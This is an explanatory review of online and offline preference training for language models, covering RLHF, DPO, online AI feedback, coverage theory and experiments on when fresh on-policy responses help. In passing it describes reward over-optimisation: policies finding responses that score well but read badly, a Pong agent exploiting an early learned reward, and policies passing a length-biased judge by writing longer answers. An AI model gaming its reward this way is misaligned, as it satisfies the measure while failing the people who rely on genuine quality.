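# Online preference training and exploration in aligning language models

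## How the loop works and how it differs from a fixed dataset

In preference training, developers show a judge several responses to the same prompt, then adjust the language model to make the kind of response the judge prefers more likely. This comes after pre-training, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text, because a model that predicts text well will not necessarily answer a question, follow an instruction or decline a dangerous request. Developers ask for comparisons because people find them much easier to give consistently than absolute scores, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) found. The judge can be a person, a reward model (a model trained on comparisons to score responses), a second language model instructed how to choose, or a program that checks whether an answer is right.

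In offline training, a developer gathers the comparisons once and trains the model on that fixed dataset. Online training is a loop in which the model generates new responses, the judge compares them, and the developer updates the model before it generates responses for the next round. Repeated rounds of online training are now routine. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November 2026, Lambert (2026) presents modern post-training as many rounds in which a reward model or a language-model judge scores new responses.

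Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and training moves probability from some responses to others.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The loop developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how an OpenAI team built InstructGPT, using what became the standard form of RLHF. Labellers first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For 33,000 prompts, the labellers then ranked several of the model's outputs, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used a third set of 31,000 prompts to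 train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Fitting a reward model to comparisons takes a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

```
P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
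                        = σ(r(A) − r(B))
```

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that the judge picks the first response. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it until the choices that labellers actually made come out as probable as possible. The rule is a strong assumption all the same: one number per response has to explain every choice, which leaves no room for a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

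In the reinforcement learning stage the developer does not simply maximise the score. The reward model is only accurate for responses somewhat like those it learned from, and a policy under enough pressure will find responses that score well and read badly. Over-optimisation is the point past which a rising score from the judge goes with falling true quality. To hold it off, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the supervised fine-tuned starting point:

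```
maximise   average of r(x, y)  −  β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

The first average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the two become more different. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

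This problem has an exact solution. The ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward:

```
π_ideal(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)
```

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives a mediocre answer (reward 1) 90% of the time and a better one (reward 2) 10% of the time. The ideal policy gives the better answer 23% of the time with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the ideal policy, whatever its reward. Responses with tiny probabilities are difficult because the ideal policy may favour them while ordinary sampling almost never produces them. Coverage is how much probability the model that supplies the data gives to the responses the ideal policy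 would produce.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model because it sums over every possible text, so the formula alone does not yield a trained model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) could estimate the optimum for short continuations and small amounts of drift by drawing many samples and reweighting them. After two million training samples, their PPO policy still fell well short of that optimum, though more training largely closed the gap.

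### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the formula in the other direction. If a reward determines an ideal policy, then a policy determines the reward for which it would be ideal. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

```
r(x, y) = β · log( π_ideal(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)
```

The last term still contains the sum that nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, put the policy in training in place of the ideal one, and the probability of the judge's choice becomes

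```
P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) )
                         − β · log( π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )
```

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference pairs. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to texts already in the dataset, so the developer doesn't need a separate reward model or any sampling during training.

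Beta determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to reach a given preference. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives every pair a 50% preference. For the formula to give a 73% preference with β = 0.1, the policy has to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to the reference model. Spread over a preferred response of a hundred tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), this shift raises the probability of each token by about 10%.

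Papers in this field often call a method a simplification of RLHF when it removes either the reward model, as DPO does, or part of PPO while keeping the reward model. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, PPO needs four models: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model, and a value network, itself a large language model, that estimates how good each token of a response is. Simpler policy-gradient methods, such as those in the style of the older REINFORCE algorithm, omit the value network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now widely used in training for reasoning, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average.

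### The loop beside offline training

The DPO formula holds for any pair of responses, whoever wrote them, so a developer can apply the same loss to an old dataset or to pairs generated seconds earlier. Both procedures below keep the reference model frozen throughout.

```
OFFLINE TRAINING
  before training:
      for each prompt, take two responses from some model
      the judge marks one preferred and one rejected
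      store all the pairs in a dataset
  repeat:
      draw a batch of pairs from the dataset
      update the policy on the batch

ONLINE TRAINING
  repeat (each pass is one round):
      draw a batch of prompts
      sample two or more responses to each from the current policy
      the judge compares them; form preference pairs
      update the policy on the pairs
```

Offline and online training update the model in the same way, but offline training generates and judges responses once, while online training does so in every round. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of which pairs to train on, describes a typical current version of the online loop, in which the current policy generates several candidates for each prompt in a batch and a selection rule picks two of them as the pair. In the simplest form of the loop, new kinds of response appear only through random sampling, which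 is passive exploration. Deliberate exploration changes the training objective or the choice of comparisons to favor untried or informative responses.

### Online, on-policy, and how often to refresh

Writers on preference training use "online" and "on-policy" almost interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. Training is online if new responses are generated and judged while it runs, and offline if they are not. It is on-policy if the current policy wrote the responses, and off-policy if an older version or a different model did.

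In DPO as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the developer samples pairs of responses from the reference model, collects labels, and trains on them. This process is offline throughout, but the first update is on-policy because the policy still matches the reference model. By the hundredth update, the policy has changed and the same dataset is off-policy. A loop that sends a judge fresh responses from a stronger model is online but also off-policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), accordingly divides online methods into on-policy and off-policy ones.

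Loops also differ in how much data they collect per round. A loop can refresh its responses after every update, or generate tens of thousands of pairs and train on them all before generating more. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this range with a single parameter, s, the number of updates between one refresh of the generating model and the next. Training is fully online at s = 1, what the paper calls semi-online at values such as 10 or 100, and offline if s is infinite, since the generating model then never changes. Less frequent refreshes let many machines generate responses in parallel without waiting for the latest update.

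Older papers usually use "online" in a different sense, to mean that people keep supplying comparisons for the reward model as the policy changes. PPO always trains on fresh responses, so the policy's training is online in the sense above even if the reward model that scores those responses was trained on comparisons from months earlier.

### From fresh comparisons to fixed datasets, 2017 to 2023

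Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players, without using language. While the policy acted, people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to their choices. When the team used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. This happened because the policy maximised a reward learned from the early comparisons, which had captured only part of what the game rewards.

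Ziegler and colleagues applied the method, together with the KL penalty, to a language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They compared a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs with one retrained 19 times on outputs from the policy as it changed. For summaries of Reddit posts, with 60,000 human labels each, labellers preferred the policy with fresh comparisons on 64% of posts according to the results table, though the introduction gives 71%. For news articles, the figure was 65%. Fresh comparisons made no real difference for continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. The summary results are uncertain, because in the same table the policy with 60,000 labels loses to the one with 30,000 on Reddit posts, which suggests that chance differences between training runs were large.

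The engineering was also difficult, because a bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training would make the whole system fail. By the time the team spotted a careless labeller, the reward model had already trained on some of that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that large batches were the right middle ground. In this approach, developers collect comparisons, train the policy with the reward model frozen, then collect again from the new policy. InstructGPT could in principle have worked this way, since Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the reward-model and reinforcement learning stages indefinitely. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

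In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic put new models in front of crowdworkers roughly every week, added the new comparisons to the old, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. They called this "iterated online" training, but acknowledged that the term was unusual because they trained a new model each time, whereas most online methods keep updating the same one. They reasoned that the reward model had been trained on too few good responses to tell them apart, and that the best available policy would supply some. They were also concerned that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's responses, so they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data varied.

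They tested the idea by training two 52-billion-parameter policies on datasets of equal size, with all other settings matched. The first dataset contained about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their early models. The second drew a third of its comparisons from those early models, a third from early models that picked the best of several samples, and a third from the models refreshed weekly. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data, so neither extra data nor better tuning explains the gain. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weekly models, because the mixed data also included the best-of-several responses.

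DPO then shifted practice toward fixed datasets by reducing the compute needed for offline training. Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public preference datasets instead of gathering their own, and they recognized that this creates a mismatch between the reference model and the model that wrote the responses. If the model that wrote the responses is not available, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses, so that it at least resembles the data's source. This reduces the mismatch at the start of training but does not address how the policy changes later.

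### An early complete loop: online AI feedback in 2024

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) put DPO back into a loop and replaced the human judge with a language model. Its models are long out of date, but the design is simple enough that it is still the standard example.

The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the Google models the team used, after supervised fine-tuning. The judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. At each step the policy generated two responses to each of 128 prompts, at a sampling temperature of 0.9 (slightly less random than the model's own probabilities). The judge received both responses with a written description of what makes a good one, and was prompted to output "1" or "2". Because language-model judges tend to favour a position, the team ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities the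 judge gave each response. They then updated the policy using the DPO loss with β = 0.1 and discarded the pairs. The loop also works with other losses, and the team tried two relatives of DPO, identity policy optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC).

The competing policies were trained with the same losses on fixed datasets of human preferences. Three human raters scored the policies' summaries of Reddit posts and their responses in two sets of conversations, one testing helpfulness and the other harmlessness.

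| Loss | Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| DPO | Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| DPO | Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| IPO | Summaries | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC | Summaries | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

When raters saw summaries from four policies together, they picked online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6%, and RLHF with AI labels in place of human ones 3%; the rest were ties. During training, offline DPO improved quickly and then dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO overtook it at around 4,000 and kept rising. The human comparison used the best version of each policy, so this drop does not inflate those figures. Length might have inflated them, because the online policy wrote longer responses and both human and AI judges tend to prefer those. However, the online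 policy also scored higher than the others among responses of similar length.

A bigger problem is that the table doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because the online policies also had a new judge, a large language model in place of human labels. Guo and colleagues also varied the judge's size. On the summaries, with Google's Gemini Pro as the evaluator, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L was the judge, 47% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S, and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which was no bigger than the policy. Human raters scored the policy trained with PaLM 2-XS about the same as offline DPO, at 3.41 against 3.46 out of 5. So on this task, fresh responses with a weak judge did no better than old responses with human labels. On helpfulness, however, a PaLM 2-S policy with the weaker PaLM 2-XS as its judge still beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

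The judge's instructions are easy to change, an advantage over a reward model, which needs new labels and retraining. When the judge was instructed to favour helpful and very short responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Quality also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, barely above the 3.19 of the model before preference training.

The policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, by which time it had used about 256,000 samples. A human judge could hardly have kept up with that many. The team tested no policy larger than PaLM 2-S and no prompts from outside the training datasets.

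Lanchantin and colleagues later ran the comparison using one reward model to rank the responses in every condition, so that only the freshness of the responses differed. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Before training, its win rate was 27% on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers to everyday requests and corrects for the advantage of longer answers. Offline DPO raised the win rate to 53% and online DPO raised it to 83%. Refreshing the responses only every tenth update raised it to 82%. The gap between offline and online DPO was much smaller on a set of 500 mathematics problems, where a program acted as the judge. The model solved 47% of them before training, 54% after offline DPO, and 59% after online DPO, with no loss when the responses were refreshed only every hundred updates.

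## Deciding whether to generate fresh responses

In Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison, fresh responses helped much more on everyday requests than on mathematics. Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on the extra work it requires. In offline training, a developer only runs the training updates. Online training also has to generate responses, which is slow because a language model writes one token at a time, and a judge has to compare them. One pass over UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 61,000 training prompts, requires about 122,000 new responses at two per prompt.

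Generating fresh responses costs more when the responses are longer. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an online research agent whose responses are long chains of actions. Its developers chose offline training because online reinforcement learning was too expensive. They had the fine-tuned starting model attempt each task several times, scored the attempts, kept about 21,000 pairs in which one attempt scored higher than the other, and ran DPO on them.

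The benefit of generating fresh responses is also less obvious than it looks. Playing more of a video game provides new information because the game gives the true score. In preference training, a reward model often scores the new responses, and that model was trained on the same fixed dataset the developer could have used directly. In that case, generating responses adds no human judgments. If it still produces a better policy, the reason must be how the training uses the information it already had.

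### The main controlled comparison

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of that gap. They needed a ground truth they could query freely, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons and treated its outputs as correct. They used this "golden" model to relabel four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, and votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' answers.

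The offline policy trained directly on the golden labels. For the online policy, the team first trained a smaller judge on the same labels, which then compared the policy's fresh responses. The policies and smaller judges had 770 million parameters each, and all the models belonged to Google's T5 family. Both policies used the IPO loss, which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and the rejected response, whereas DPO aims for an ever larger one. The golden judge scored the policies by their win rate against a strong fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

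Comparing two policies after the same number of updates can be misleading, because one may have moved much further from the reference model and so had more chance both to improve and to over-optimise. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies at equal KL divergence from the reference model. They did not equalise compute, and the online policy used more.

On all four datasets, both kinds of policy improved at first and then got worse as the divergence grew, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. The online policy generally did better at the same divergence, and its best win rate was higher on every dataset. The lead was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Poor tuning of the offline policy can't explain the lead, because the team tried three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths offline, but only a single setting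 online.

### Five explanations for the gap

The most natural explanation is that the online policy was trained on a wider range of responses, since a changing policy keeps producing new ones. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved everything from an online run (every prompt, pair of responses and verdict) and trained a new policy offline on the saved data. Keeping the data in its original order can't test the explanation, because the new policy starts from the same point and receives the same batches in the same sequence, so it goes through the same updates and ends up as the same model. The team confirmed this, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the hardware.

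So they shuffled the order, which meant the new policy trained on exactly the examples that the online policy had seen, but a batch no longer came from a model resembling the one in training. An early batch, for example, might contain responses that the online policy wrote near the end of its run. The shuffled data gave little improvement over the original fixed dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result.

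The data does not have to match the policy exactly. Slight shuffling of the data left performance steady, and only heavy shuffling lowered it. This fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that partly refreshed training can do about as well as fully online training.

Better responses do not necessarily make a fixed dataset more useful. Tang and colleagues took the finished online policy, which wrote much better responses than the starting model, sampled both sides of every pair from it, and had the golden judge label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Pairing responses from a midway online policy with responses from the finished one, to give a clearer contrast, did not help either. Taking at least one response in each pair from the starting model did help. Such data is on-policy for the first stretch of training, so it allows one solid step of improvement.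 The original datasets were hard to beat for the same reason, because the team had fine-tuned the starting model on both sides of the pairs in those datasets.

More accurate classification did not make policies generate better responses, so it does not seem to explain the gap between online and offline training. A policy trained with DPO or IPO can act as a judge because its probabilities imply which of two responses it ranks higher. Offline policies peaked at around 70% agreement with the golden judge on training pairs, while a separately trained judge reached 70–90%. Among the offline policies, however, accuracy had little relation to win rate, and the online policies classified the fixed pairs no better than chance while generating better responses. The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected response. Offline training widened this gap mostly by lowering the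 probability of both, with the rejected response falling further, so the policy ranked the pairs more accurately but became less likely to generate the preferred responses.

The problem might also come from any loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses. Tang and colleagues tried Best-of-2, which instead discards the rejected response and trains the policy to imitate the preferred one. The online version still beat ordinary offline training, again except on Chatbot Arena, but training on the shuffled data now did about as well as the online run. So the range of responses explains the gap quite well for imitation, but poorly for losses that lower the probability of rejected responses. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a response the policy would hardly ever write doesn't usefully correct the policy, and the freed probability can go to any other response.

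Larger policies might not need fresh responses, although the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly at 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled data narrowed faster on two of the three datasets tested, which suggests that the range of responses matters relatively more for larger models.

All of these policies are small by current standards, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only public datasets and no state-of-the-art models. They also measured everything on training prompts, so the results do not cover new prompts. The smaller judge imitated another T5 model, which is probably easier than predicting people's preferences and may have favoured online training. Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments with a Llama model make it unlikely that the advantage is limited to T5, but they do not repeat the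 test of what causes it.

### What an offline method needs from its data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, approach the same gap mathematically and conclude that coverage is the cause. At first sight, the shuffled-data test contradicts them. The two papers mean different things by the word, though, and Song and colleagues' meaning is much more demanding. They assume that the reference model wrote the dataset and define two conditions:

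```
global coverage:  π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_global
                  for every policy π, every prompt x and every response y

local coverage:   π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_local
                  only for policies within a set KL divergence of π_ref
```

Global coverage requires that no response the policy might produce be too rare in the distribution the data came from. Song and colleagues prove that without it, DPO and IPO can fail completely even if they fit the dataset almost perfectly.

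The proof uses a case with three possible responses, but the reference model produces only two of them. Suppose that DPO learns the rewards of those two responses but sets each of them 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, the policy's probability for each response is then about 9.5% too low, since e^(−0.01/0.1) ≈ 0.905. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the missing 9.5% goes to the third response, which no judge has seen and which may be terrible. The DPO loss cannot correct this, because it depends only on responses in the dataset. In RLHF the developer samples from the policy, so the third response turns up in about one sample in ten, and the KL penalty on those samples pushes its probability back down.

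If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy can't exceed 2R/β, so only policies within that distance matter and local coverage is enough. The guarantees have the same form in both cases:

```
DPO:    shortfall from the ideal policy  ≤  constant · C_global · √error
RLHF:   shortfall from the ideal policy  ≤  constant · C_local  · √error
```

Here "error" is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. C_local is never larger than C_global and can be far smaller. A real language model gives every text some probability, so C_global is finite, but it can be enormous. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 10%, another policy can make that response up to 10^100 times as likely, and a bound multiplied by such a number is too large to guarantee anything. Song and colleagues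 point out that C_local can also be very large, so their result for RLHF assumes that it is reasonably small.

This account suggests a compromise in which fresh responses are used only to compute the KL penalty, with no judge evaluating them. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) does this by adding the penalty to ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. They tested it on summarizing Reddit posts with two small Pythia models, and GPT-4 judged the results.

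| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 26.0% before training to 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. So stopping the drift gives part of the benefit of fresh responses without anyone having to judge them. HyPO still did worse than PPO on the summaries. Song and colleagues think this may mean their theory leaves out part of what makes online training better, such as a separate reward model that generalises better than the policy does.

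Tang and colleagues' shuffled-data test therefore refutes only the looser idea that online training wins because its dataset contains more varied responses. It doesn't contradict the theorem. The saved data from an online run is a finite sample from a few related policies and falls far short of global coverage, so the theorem allows an offline method to fail on it in any order. Tang and colleagues also trained a model with offline IPO on the finished policy's responses. In theory, the result should have been better than that policy, but it was much worse. They suspect that coverage is again the problem, because the theory assumes that every possible response has some probability of appearing in the data.

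The experiment does not confirm the theorem either. Almost no real dataset has global coverage, so the theorem allows for offline training to fail on nearly all of them, but it does not predict how badly. It also does not include order, which made the difference in Tang and colleagues' test. Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed, whereas *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses how it improves during on-policy DPO.

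### When the responses the judge wants are rare

Fresh responses help more on some tasks than on others. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when they matter. The researchers set artificial goals for response length, so they always knew the true reward, but they trained the language models against a reward model learned from comparisons. In one task, the best response was as short as possible, and the reference model rarely produced such responses. In another, the best response had the dataset's average length, which the reference model produced very often.

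The team then varied how fresh the data was. Each update used 64 responses, and the policy generated between 64 and 256 at a time, so the oldest responses were up to three updates out of date. In the task that rewarded short responses, fresher data led PPO to shorter responses in fewer updates. When the target was the average length, freshness made almost no difference, and runs with the freshest data were sometimes unstable. Fresh data helped most when the team also filled the dataset with artificially shortened responses, which were unlike the reference model's.

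DPO showed the same pattern: on-policy DPO learned faster than offline DPO and ended with a better policy when the target was far from the reference model's usual outputs, but all the methods did about equally well when it was close. Fresher data also gave better results on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, though that test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model and another reward model in place of human preferences.

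If the policy already usually gives the kind of response the judge prefers, a fixed dataset is probably enough. Tajwar and colleagues note that their result depends on the judge being right about responses unlike the reference model's, so the comparisons it learned from must include such responses. They did not study how the reward model's quality affects the result.

Length is also an unusually easy goal to reach because a policy can approach it in small steps, which isn't true of many skills. A policy that writes 200 words will sometimes write 180, the judge will prefer the shorter response, and the next version will sometimes write 160.

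### When fixed data wins

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found cases in which fresh responses gave worse results than fixed ones. They compared three models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on human preferences; a supervised version of Zephyr (7 billion parameters); and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), which the team fine-tuned. The fixed data was UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a variety of language models. For the fresh data, they sampled two responses to each of the same prompts from the current policy at the start of each round. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after one and two rounds of DPO.

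| Training data | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, fresh responses raised Llama-3's win rate by 9.5 points, while fixed ones raised it by 3.1. Zephyr instead gained more from fixed responses (12.7 points) than from fresh ones (5.6). Phi-2 got slightly worse with fresh responses. On a test of 805 prompts, Phi-2's changes are small enough that they may be mostly noise, but Zephyr's are too large for that. After one round on fixed responses, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from fresh ones. Using fresh responses from the beginning would have left it with a final win rate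 of 19.2% instead of 33.3%.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the policy has not yet learned the judge's preferences and rarely produces responses that meet them, so it needs varied examples from other sources. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the policy can already produce good responses and benefits more from high-quality data, which its own samples now provide.

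To separate the effects of these properties from that of freshness, they trained Zephyr on pairs sampled from Llama-3, which were off-policy for Zephyr but higher in quality and less varied than UltraFeedback. (They measure variety by how differently a model rates the two responses in a pair, which is closer to contrast.) In the first round, Zephyr reached 13.5% with Llama-3's responses, about the same as with its own and well below the 20.8% it reached with UltraFeedback. In a second round after UltraFeedback, it reached 29.3% with Llama-3's responses, compared with 23.8% with more UltraFeedback and 33.3% with its own responses. Quality therefore seems to account for much of the second-round gain, and freshness for some of it. This evidence comes from only one model and one alternative dataset.

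The same experiment helps reconcile Sun and colleagues' results with those of Tang and colleagues, who gained almost nothing from a fixed dataset of very good responses. Those responses all came from one policy's training run, much as Llama-3's responses all came from one model, while UltraFeedback mixes responses from strong and weak models. Tajwar and colleagues saw a related difference. When they ran offline DPO on UltraFeedback with a 7-billion-parameter model, the preferred responses became more likely. When they used a small model and pairs that the reference model had generated, both responses in a pair became less likely. They attribute the difference partly to how distinct the two responses are.

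This is harder to reconcile with Tajwar and colleagues' main result, since good responses are rare for a weak model. The difference is probably whether the policy can reach good responses in steps. Fresh comparisons between two bad answers may teach it only which is less bad, whereas a fixed dataset can contain a good one. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference optimisation "remains constrained by what the learner actually produces."

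### A test before each round

Sun and colleagues turned the two stages into a test that a developer can run before choosing the data for a round:

```
for each of about 2,000 prompts:
    take two responses from the current policy
    take the two responses in the fixed dataset
    have the judge compare each policy response with each dataset response
score = share of these comparisons that the policy's responses win
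if score > 0.5:  train on fresh responses
otherwise:       train on the fixed dataset
```

They estimate that it takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO over the full dataset. Llama-3 scored between 0.62 and 0.69 in every test, and fresh responses were always better for it. Phi-2 scored at most 0.25, and fixed data was always at least slightly better. Zephyr scored 0.40 at the start and 0.66 after a round on fixed data, which again matched the results. The scores also matched the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, which scored below 0.5 throughout and did better on fixed data, although Pythia's win rates never reached 3%.

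The test was also sometimes wrong. Zephyr scored 0.58 after a round on its own responses, yet fixed data then added 8.5 points and fresh data only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of length-controlled comparisons with the fixed data in a separate check. The test failed more seriously when they replaced DPO with the SLiC loss. Llama-3 scored 0.66 after a round on fixed data, but training on fresh responses then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. DPO caused no such collapse with the same kind of data, so the score reflects the data but doesn't predict whether training will be stable. The score also depends on the judge. If the judge prefers long answers, a policy that has only learned to write longer ones will pass.

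The evidence supports running this test first, with the judge that will supervise the loop. If the dataset's responses clearly win, the developer should train on them for a round and test again, since Zephyr's best result came from that sequence. If the policy's responses clearly win, generating fresh ones is worthwhile where the policy still rarely shows the behaviour the judge prefers, but probably not where it already does so most of the time. If the score is near one half, a short training run on each kind of data, scored by a different judge, is a better guide than the test.

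Some developers will find that the policy wins but be unable to afford a loop of repeated sampling and training. If they can pay for only a single batch, Tang and colleagues' comparison of datasets suggests sampling at least one response in every pair from the model they are about to train. *OffSeeker*'s developers sampled both responses this way.

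## Generating the responses to compare

A developer who generates fresh responses has to choose the prompts, the model to sample from, the number of candidates per prompt, the sampling temperature, and the two candidates to pair. Two model reports give examples of these choices. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company 01.AI, is dated but describes a production model trained with an online loop. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) covers a recent family of open Japanese and English models.

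| Choice | Yi-Lightning | LLM-jp-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Public datasets, plus synthetic hard prompts | Mostly a random sample of the fine-tuning prompts |
| Model sampled | Fine-tuned model, then the latest policy | Fine-tuned model |
| Candidates per prompt | 16 in the online rounds | 4 |
| Temperature | Several | 1.0 |
| Judge | In-house reward model | gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model |
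| Pair | Highest score against lowest, with a minimum gap | Highest score against lowest, with a minimum gap and a length limit |
| Online rounds | 2 | None |

01.AI first trained on a fixed dataset, and its details on temperature and the minimum gap apply to that stage. For the two online rounds, it reports only that it generated 16 candidates and used the reward model to form a pair. LLM-jp-4's developers generated a single batch of responses, so their training is offline, on data that starts out on-policy. Yi-Lightning ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena when it appeared in October 2024, but its report has no comparison showing how much these settings contributed.

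### Prompts

Reusing the fine-tuning prompts takes little work, and the policy can already answer them. But it may answer some so consistently that all the candidates get the same score, in which case the prompt yields no pair. LLM-jp-4's developers got 5,000 usable pairs from one set of mathematics problems when their 8-billion-parameter model reasoned briefly, but only 874 when it reasoned at length, probably because all four candidates were correct more often with longer reasoning. A high share of discarded prompts is a sign that the prompts are too easy, or so hard that every candidate fails.

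To get harder prompts, 01.AI scored existing prompts for complexity, combined the most complex ones with text from the web to write new ones, and removed near-duplicates. It then balanced the set by difficulty, subject and how clear the user's intent was. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) instead describes concentrating on writing, instruction following and safety. It reports that preference training helps most on tasks where a judge can tell a better answer from a worse one but nobody can list what makes an answer right.

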